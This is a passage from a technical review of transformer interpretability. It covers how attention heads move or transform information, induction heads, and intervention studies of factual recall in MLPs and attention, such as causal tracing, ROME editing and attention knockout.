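Vaswani and colleagues had described the heads as one unit that stacks their results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, so each head in a layer works independently and adds its own output to the residual stream.

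The formula also limits what a head can carry. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 12 heads in a layer has 64. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is 768 by 768, but the head reduces the vector it reads to 64 numbers before writing its output. It loses whatever lies outside those 64 dimensions, so even a head that copies perfectly delivers only a small part of the original vector.

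The team wrote that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They saw their contribution as using such observations to reverse-engineer models.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head's four matrices affect its behaviour only through two products, $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the QK circuit and $W_O W_V$ in the OV circuit. The individual matrices have no fixed meaning because, for example, doubling $W_K$ and halving $W_Q$ leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

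In a one-layer model without MLPs, one can follow both circuits from the input tokens to the predictions. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the function from tokens to scores is

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big).$$

The term with $\mathrm{Id}$ stays within one position, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head. Its matrix shows, for each token the head might attend to, how much attending to it raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A second matrix, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

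Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and read them as skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. In "keep … in mind", a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". The same head can handle "keep … at bay". The current token affects how much weight the head gives "keep", but not what information the head moves from it. So a head that raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". The researchers frequently found such errors in their models but did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

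These errors show that the separation of the two circuits affects a trained model's behavior. The examples are also a problem for the claim that attention moves information, because neither "mind" nor "bay" is a copy of "keep". Another head attends from "K" to "Israel" and raises the score of "nes", a piece of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. The OV circuit has turned one word into part of another, which most people would call a transformation. However, these models had no MLPs that could have done this instead.

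### One routing, two results

The smallest case that separates routing from content has two positions and two dimensions. Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, and suppose position 2 gives a weight of 0.9 to position 1 and 0.1 to itself. If $W_O W_V$ is the identity matrix, the head writes

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) = (0.9,\ 0.1)$$

at position 2. If $W_O W_V$ swaps the two coordinates, the head writes

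$$0.9\,(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) = (0.1,\ 0.9).$$

Both heads have the same attention pattern. If the first coordinate stands for "small" and the second for "large", the head with the identity matrix reads mostly "small" and delivers mostly "small", while the swapping head also reads mostly "small" but delivers mostly "large". Trained models may also contain heads like the swapping one, and researchers have proposed "opposite heads" to explain how a model gets from a word to its antonym.

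Both heads have the form $A \otimes W_O W_V$, so the form gives no reason to prefer "moves" to "transforms" as a description of what heads do. Elhage and colleagues supply a further reason for caution in an appendix, where they show that every convolution has this form as well:

$$W * x = \sum_v A^v \otimes W_v.$$

Here $A^v$ always selects the position at offset $v$, such as the previous one, and $W_v$ is the convolution's matrix for that offset. People usually describe the convolutional layers of an image classifier as detecting edges or curves, although part of that detection happens in the non-linearity that follows. If every operation of this form counted as moving information, convolutions would too.

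### What a frozen pattern leaves out

Separating the circuits led Elhage and colleagues to a thought experiment. They imagined running an attention-only model once and recording every attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the next-token scores are a linear function of the input tokens, because every remaining step is a matrix multiplication or an addition. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that softmax is the only non-linear step in a head, and compared frozen patterns to wiring that the model sets up afresh for each text.

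An ordinary run recomputes this wiring whenever the text changes, and that makes the head non-linear. Suppose that in the example, position 2 scores each position at 2.2 times the first coordinate of its vector. The scores are 2.2 and 0, and softmax turns them into the weights 0.9 and 0.1. Now double $x_1$ to $(2, 0)$ and keep the identity matrix for $W_O W_V$:

| Attention pattern | Weight on position 1 | Output at position 2 |
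|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.90 | (1.80, 0.10) |
| Recomputed | 0.99 | (1.98, 0.01) |

A linear head would give the output in the top row. In the real head, changing $x_1$ changes both the content and the weight it receives, and the larger weight on position 1 leaves less for position 2.

Freezing the attention pattern is a legitimate way to study what a head delivers, but it takes the choice of source as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) describes how much this can hide. Kamath, Ameisen and their colleagues at Anthropic had been tracing how one feature, a direction in the activations with a recognisable meaning, influences another in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they had held the attention patterns constant to keep the influences linear. One prompt asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A,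 B and C. The resulting graph showed that the model answered "B" because information had come from the token "B", but not why the model had attended to B rather than A or C, which was the problem it had to solve. When the researchers also decomposed the attention scores, they found that the heads involved were attending to a "correct answer" feature.

### Identities, findings, interpretations and limits

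Calling moving information the "fundamental action" of attention heads restates the position claim if it describes their wiring, but it is an interpretation that could turn out to be wrong if it describes what trained heads mostly do.

The table sorts the main statements in the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

| Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A head computes $(A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$ | Identity | Nothing beyond the design of the head |
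| With frozen patterns, an attention-only model is linear | Identity | Leaving out normalisation |
| The choice of source is separable from what the head writes | Identity | Taking the attention pattern as given |
| Moving information is the fundamental action of heads | Interpretation | What "moving" includes |
| Ten of 12 heads in a one-layer model copy | Finding | One trained model and the choice of statistic |
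| Two-layer models learn heads that continue repeated text | Finding | Trained attention-only models |
| Heads in small two-layer models often compose in only one way | Finding, later corrected | A calculation with a software bug |
| The team had much less success with MLPs | Limit of scope | The state of research in 2021 |
| Freezing does not make an MLP linear as it does a head | Limit of scope | The MLP's activation function |

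The word "separable" also needs some care, because the two circuits have separate weights but read the same residual stream.

### Copying heads

The evidence that heads carry information unchanged begins with one-layer models, in which Elhage and colleagues reported that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, its OV circuit raises that token's score, and its QK circuit mostly picks out tokens that could plausibly come next.

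Some of this copying is less direct. The tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". The team counted this as copying, and it does reproduce a name from earlier in the text, but the head promotes a different token from the one it read.

To summarise a table with billions of entries, they turned to eigenvalues. If $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is the OV circuit from tokens to scores, an eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $Mu = \lambda u$. A positive $\lambda$ means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises the scores of its own members. The usual summary, which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out, is

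$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}.$$

The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. In the two-head example above, the identity matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so it scores 1, while the swap has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it scores 0. The count of 10 copying heads out of 12 is based on this measure, and reading through the tables gave the same impression.

Elhage and colleagues had a specific reason for their caution about the measure: a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own scores. A small example is

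$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Attending to the second token adds the second column to the scores, which raises the first token by 3 and lowers the second by 1. The head scores a perfect 1, yet it works against one of its two tokens. The team described positive eigenvalues as evidence of "copying on average".

They also tried other measures, such as the diagonal of $M$, which shows how each token affects its own score. Its entries leaned strongly positive. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem because, as they noted, the diagonal entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues. Copying is also hard to define, because a head can seem to copy something other than a token. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose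 the right pronoun or verb form.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of statistic. A one-layer model without MLPs can only combine predictions from the current token with skip-trigrams, and one of the most useful things it can do with skip-trigrams is repeat a word from earlier in the text. Most of its heads copy, but we can't infer from this how common copying is in a model with 50 more layers.

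Later researchers have kept the measure, sometimes in altered form. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* applied it to a one-layer model with two heads and found that one head copies and the other has a mixed set of eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), which studies false statements by models given source documents, describes the calculation as too computationally demanding for large models and uses the sum of the diagonal to estimate whether most eigenvalues are positive. A single large eigenvalue can distort this estimate. For example, the eigenvalues 5, −1, −1 and −1 have a positive sum, but three of the four are negative. The original paper had also given a way to reduce the computation. Multiplying the matrices in a different order leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so they can be calculated from a 64 by 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows.

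Large models now provide a related measurement. Feng (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, looked for heads whose matrix $T = W_O W_V$ nearly satisfies

$$T^2 = \alpha T$$

for some number $\alpha$. Applying such a matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once, apart from the scale. If $\alpha$ is positive, the head preserves the directions of everything in one subspace and discards the rest, which is about as close to carrying something unchanged as a head of limited width can come. In six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, between 4% and 8% of the heads met Feng's threshold. Pairing the output matrix of one head with the value matrix of another from the same layer never did.

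In 7,304 heads from nine models, Feng also scrambled the alignment between the directions each head reads and those it writes. The median score fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. Training evidently aligns reading and writing in most heads, but only a small minority come near the exact form. These percentages aren't comparable with 10 out of 12, because Feng's measure is stricter and stays within the residual stream instead of going from tokens to scores.

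Both measures can miss heads that carry information faithfully. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that published the framework, also has exercises in which readers construct heads by hand. One of these heads copies the numbers in dimensions 0 to 3 of the previous token into dimensions 8 to 11 of the current one. This preserves all four numbers, and a later head can read them. But the head writes only to dimensions it doesn't read, so all the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ are zero, and so is $T^2$. "Largely unchanged" could mean that the same vector arrives, or that a later component can still recover the content. The transport claim is much easier to defend under the second meaning, but almost any linear map, including the swap, would then count as transport for at least part of the content.

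### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways this can happen: an earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves from there.

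V-composition turns two heads into something like a single head, with the same structure as a path in the expansion by Dong and colleagues:

$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}), \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h} W_V^{h}.$$

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the combination of two attention heads a virtual attention head, and describes the result of combining two movements of information as another movement. Algebraically, combining two transformations also gives another transformation. If two heads each swap the two coordinates of a vector, the second swap undoes the first, so a head can change the information it moves even when the whole path copies it.

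K-composition produced the paper's best-known finding, the induction head. Nanda's example in the AXRP interview is a text in which "James Bond" appears and "James" later comes up again:

1. At "Bond", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes that it was "James".
2. At the second "James", a second-layer head forms a query for "James". The key at "Bond" now contains "preceded by James", so the two match.
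3. The second-layer head attends to "Bond" and copies it, which raises the score of "Bond" as the next token.

One layer is not enough for this, because the vector at "Bond" contains nothing about its neighbour until a head has put it there.

The evidence for this account of induction heads is better than the evidence for copying in one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of random tokens that repeated three times. The statistics of ordinary text could not help predict these tokens, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The weights also fit the account. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit, as copying requires, and in the part of the QK circuit that goes through the previous-token head, as matching identical tokens requires. The team had selected these heads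 because their connection to the previous-token head was large, which gave no reason to expect its eigenvalues to be positive.

They also tested whether copying information through successive heads mattered. They froze all the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly, each time letting information pass through one more head on its way to the output, and recorded how much the predictions improved. Paths through two heads added little. In that model, first-layer heads were useful mainly because they influenced where later heads attended, and less because their output reached the prediction directly or through a second head's values.

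An induction head therefore supports the claim that attention moves information, but counts against the claim that it does only that. Its OV circuit copies a token, but to find the right one, the head has to search the context by comparing the current token with the predecessor of every earlier token. Nanda called this "genuinely non-trivial computation" in the same interview.

The promised follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), extended the work to larger models. According to Nanda, they found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". In the 3–10% of heads most involved, they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the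 key side of the QK circuits. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The heads could still copy, so finding the name depended on how they computed attention scores.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same division in other heads of that model. One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it, which helps the model end the line. Its OV circuit works as in literal induction, and only the matching is looser. Another head helps the model repeat something it has already marked as relevant, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question. Its OV circuit copies in every case they examined, while its QK circuit responds to many kinds of relevance.

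One head that responds to places shows how much computation attention scores can involve. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.17), but the head's weights turn them into queries and keys that point in clearly different directions (−0.47), so the head attends most to the foreign city.

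These are case studies of a few heads, and the team expected narrow tests to show only part of what a head does. An early head they examined links the parts of split years and of long words, and also helps measure the length of a line. A head that clearly copies on one task may do something unrelated on other text.

### The corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that small two-layer models often contain only one type of composition, which is K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. They based this on a diagram of composition scores. For K-composition, the score was

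$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}, \qquad W_{QK}^{h} = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^{h},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries.

After publication, they found a bug in their software. To save time, it multiplied the matrices in a different order. That is harmless for eigenvalues but not for this measure of size. For example, if

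$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

then $PQ$ is zero while $QP$ equals $P$, although both products have only zero eigenvalues. By accident, the software had measured how far an induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this, and most other connections don't, so the diagram looked cleaner than the model was.

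In the corrected diagram, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. In particular, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction leaves the described mechanism intact but contradicts the claim that it was the only composition in the model.

Nanda told AXRP that the original claim was "probably just wrong", citing work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Researchers there had found that an induction head limited to matching a single token performed much worse than one that could also match several nearby tokens. The multi-token head also uses Q-composition, because its query has to include the tokens before the current one. Nanda had not checked these results personally.

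In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Nanda later advised newcomers to study the paper's QK and OV circuits closely but to skim or skip the parts on tensor products and eigenvalues. This is sensible advice for learning how heads work, but the eigenvalues are the paper's main quantitative evidence that trained heads copy. Readers who skip them get the framework and the "fundamental action" sentence without that evidence.

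### The missing MLPs

The paper offers almost no evidence that MLPs transform information. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because attention heads posed new problems and partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding MLPs. They called this omission a major weakness. MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the researchers expected their methods to explain less than the remaining third because many heads interact with MLPs.

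There is also a mathematical obstacle. In a one-layer transformer, again without biases and normalisation, the inputs to the MLP's neurons are

$$a_{\text{pre}} = \Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_{\text{in}} W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_{\text{in}} W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\Big)\, t,$$

where $t$ holds the input tokens. With frozen attention patterns, this is as linear as everything else, and one can read from it how each token excites or inhibits a neuron. But the neuron then applies GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Freezing the attention patterns does not remove that non-linearity, so the linear expansion stops there. One has to find out what individual neurons represent, and the team could rarely do so. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

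GeLU makes an MLP non-linear, but an attention head is also non-linear when its attention pattern is free to change, so non-linearity alone does not show that MLPs do the computing. The team could not say in general what trained MLPs use their non-linearity for. Chris Olah, who led the project, wrote in a February 2023 comment that the paper's "biggest weakness" had been how little it helped in understanding MLPs.

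In an AXRP interview, Nanda said the key-value reading of MLPs was probably part of the explanation, but a limited part. If a neuron only detected one vector and added another, the component that wrote the first vector could have written both. Nanda therefore expected most neurons to use their non-linearity for some internal processing. This is a reasonable argument for the computation claim, but Nanda offered it as an off-the-cuff opinion and had not studied the key-value results closely.

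Researchers at Anthropic have since come to see attention as harder to interpret than MLPs. Luger and colleagues write that transcoders can break much of an MLP layer's computation into interpretable features, though imperfectly, and that nobody yet knows how to do the same for an attention layer. Kamath and colleagues also describe the two components differently from the 2021 paper. They write that MLPs process information within a position, while attention layers "conditionally move and process information" between positions.

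## Intervention studies of factual recall

The circuits framework gave evidence that some attention heads copy information, but very little about what MLPs do. Experiments on factual recall began to provide that evidence in 2021. In most of them, researchers gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", altered something inside the model, and measured how the probability of "Seattle" changed. A 2022 study combined the two halves of the slogan into one mechanism, in which MLPs act as memories in one step and attention heads copy information in another.

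### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from the key-value reading of MLPs and looked for the neurons that express a particular fact. They used BERT-base, a fill-in-the-blank model with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___."

They gave every neuron a score. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be its normal activation. Then

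$$\text{score} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0).$$

The second equality follows from ordinary calculus, and it means that the score is how much the answer's probability would fall if one switched off that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, and discarded those that did not recur across most rewordings of the same fact.

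Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The team adjusted the cut-off until this average fell between two and five, so the small number is not a finding. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for being very active changed it by less than 2%. The 29% is partly due to selection, since Dai and colleagues had picked the neurons whose removal was expected to lower the probability most. They also tested the neurons on new sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 when the blank stood for the answer, but only 0.019 when the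 sentence mentioned the subject and the blank stood for some other word. Neurons that store the link between Ireland and Dublin would behave this way, but so would neurons that promote "Dublin" whenever something else has made it a likely answer.

The experiments could not separate these possibilities, because they covered only MLP neurons at the blank, where the model makes its prediction. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers. An attention head, or an MLP at the word "Ireland", could have recalled the capital earlier.

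### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared MLPs and attention at every position in the prompt. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on the same text:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its internal vectors. They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, already knew. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
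2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The average probability falls to 8.5%.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put one recorded vector back in its place. The model computes everything after that point from the mixture of clean and corrupted vectors.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the probability it brings back:

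$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points on average. This result was surprising because the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, far from that token.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

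| Outputs restored | Position | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Attention | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

The contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 concerns where each component matters, since attention at the end of the prompt recovered more than the MLPs did at the subject. It does not show that MLPs matter more than attention for facts, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Some of the result also follows from the position claim, because only an attention head can bring information about the subject to the last position. The architecture does not require the MLPs at the subject to matter, so their effect there is a finding about trained weights.

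In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject token in a low layer but kept the later MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. The restored vector then lost its effect. Vectors restored in higher layers kept most of their effect, and fixing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs did not cause a similar loss. Information about the subject in the lower layers therefore contributes to factual recall mainly by passing through the middle MLPs.

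### Storing and copying

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs receive a vector encoding the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy the accumulated information to the last token. They noted that this agreed with the 2020 study of MLPs as key-value memories and with the copying role that Elhage and colleagues had described for attention.

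Tracing shows that MLP outputs at the subject and attention outputs at the end both affect the answer, but it gives weaker support for the copying step. It does not compare the information that leaves the subject with what arrives at the end, so the claim that this information is copied rests on earlier work on small models without MLPs.

Individual traces also did not all follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the subject tokens. Meng and colleagues wrote that attention parameters might play a larger role in storing facts in these models.

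### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP stores a fact, it should be possible to change the fact by editing that MLP. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to do this. ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a store in which the key $k$ is the vector of all the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token and the value is $Wk$. The 2020 study had treated each neuron as a separate memory.

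To make the store return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ while disturbing its other contents as little as possible, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ is calculated from the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ confirms that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, the output for any other key $k$ changes by

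$$(k_* \cdot k)\,(v_* - W k_*).$$

A subject whose key is perpendicular to $k_*$ is unaffected, while one with an overlap of 0.3 receives 30% of the change.

The key is an average over several texts that end with the subject. The value comes from a search for a vector that, in place of the MLP's output, makes the model give the new answer.

The edits worked well on 7,500 false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for essentially all of the original prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. One edited model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was across from St. Peter's Basilica. Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues had little effect on GPT-2 XL. The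 false answer was more probable than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried to edit attention. They trained the query, key and value matrices of one late layer so that the model would say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, limiting how much each weight could change. The model gave the new location after the original prompt but elsewhere still called the tower a symbol of France. They took this as support for their view that MLPs recall facts and late attention predicts words.

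That comparison is weak because it changed the editing method along with the component. In the paper's main benchmark, fine-tuning a single layer under a similar limit also generalised badly, reaching 48.7% on paraphrases. The attention edit also left out the output matrix, which is half of the OV circuit.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original fact was stored where the edit was made. The search for $v_*$ runs through the rest of the model, so it can find a vector strong enough to override whatever the other layers contribute.

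### Localisation against editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used ROME to edit each one separately at nine layers, and measured how much each edit raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

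Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet edits in that range still succeeded. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

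One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Even in the most favourable case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

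In their view, tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, so they did not conclude that tracing is wrong. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong addition at one layer can outweigh what several others added. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

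This removes much of ROME's apparent support for the claim that MLPs store facts. The tracing results still stand, including the experiment in which restoring the vector no longer helped when the MLP outputs were held fixed. But Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLPs, so their results don't show how storage is divided between MLPs and attention.

### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

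*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined the step that Meng and colleagues had called copying. The study used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly with "Apple".

Their main method, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. They justified it with the position claim. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL) because information might otherwise pass through the layer before or after.

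Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("owned by") before information about the subject.

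Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's vector contains by that stage. They applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the outputs of ten early MLPs at that position cut that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence for the computation claim, because the MLPs add many properties of the subject before the model has processed the words that specify which one is needed.

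For the last step, Geva and colleagues decoded what each layer's attention added at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer ranked the model's answer first among all tokens. The MLPs at the same position did so in 31.3%.

### Heads that hold facts

If attention only copied the answer, the answer should already be prominent in the subject's vector. When the answer ranked first in attention's output, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens but far from first. The heads were selecting or converting something, although the logit lens may miss an answer that the subject's vector encodes in a form the output layer cannot decode.

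Geva and colleagues then looked for the facts in the heads themselves. As Elhage and colleagues had done for smaller models, they calculated a table of the tokens each head promotes,

$$E^\top W_O W_V E,$$

where the columns of $E$ are the token embeddings. A head that only copied would promote "Germany" when it attended to "Germany". A head that promotes "Berlin" holds the link between the country and its capital in its own weights.

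In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head promoted most for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-J the figure was 39.3%. The facts in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers, and the heads that appeared most often held hundreds of facts.

This is direct evidence against the idea that attention only moves information. When such a head moves something from "Germany" to the end of the prompt, it also does the recall that is supposed to happen in MLPs. Geva and colleagues point out that the table is an approximation, because it uses raw embeddings, while real heads read vectors that earlier layers have already changed. A head that only copies would also pass the test whenever the answer was part of the subject's name.

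When the researchers gave the attention heads the subject's vector from an early layer, before the MLPs had enriched it, the heads extracted up to 50% fewer answers. Recall in these models thus depended on both what the MLPs had written at the subject and how the heads translated it.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found more varied behaviour in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's effect on the answer according to the tokens it came from. Some heads, called subject heads, attend mainly to the subject and extract one kind of property whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads attend mainly to the words of the question. After "is in the country of", they promote the names of many countries, and the subject has little effect on which ones. Other heads, called mixed heads, do both.

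The correct answer ranks highest because these contributions add up. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, subject heads promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", relation heads promote countries, and so both promote "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs at the end of the prompt also promote many answers of the right type. Both heads and MLPs here turn the word "country" into a list of countries, which is hard to describe as moving information unchanged.

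### Looking up an athlete's sport

None of this explains how the early MLPs find the right properties. Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work that out in 2023 for one narrow task, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. They tested the same Pythia model on 1,500 athletes.

Identifying an athlete's sport from their name is difficult because athletes share names. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so neither token is enough to determine the sport, and the model has to use the combination. The researchers concluded that early attention layers first bring the parts of the name together at the name's last token. They concluded that several early MLPs then in effect compute a logical AND of those parts, producing a representation from which a linear map can extract the sport.

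To isolate the lookup, they ran five of the model's MLP layers on their own, without attention, on a sum of vectors for the parts of the name. These layers identified the sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. Always guessing the most common of the three sports would be right much less often, unless one sport dominated the set. This is some of the clearest evidence that trained MLPs can look up facts, and it doesn't depend on rewriting weights.

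The team could not explain how the five layers perform the lookup or trace it to particular neurons or a single layer. Cutting the connections between the layers broke the lookup, so the layers were not simply repeating the same work. The team suggested treating the early MLPs as a large embedding table for names and phrases, with possibly no further internal structure to find. This does not fit well with the idea that a few knowledge neurons store each fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes how to construct fact-storing MLPs that work inside a one-layer transformer, but whether training produces anything similar is an open question.

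### The last MLP of GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that knowledge neurons do not store facts, at least in the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2. Balogh describes 27 of that MLP's 3,072 neurons as a routing circuit. "Routing" here means that these neurons indicate whether the MLP should correct the current prediction or leave it alone, not that they move information between positions.

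The evidence for that role comes from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of the neurons are active on most ordinary text. The MLP raised the probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points on average when none of them was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were. The pattern fits earlier findings that the last MLPs often work against the leading prediction. Balogh calls the circuit diagnostic rather than causal, because switching off the neuron that best signals a correction barely affects the model's performance.

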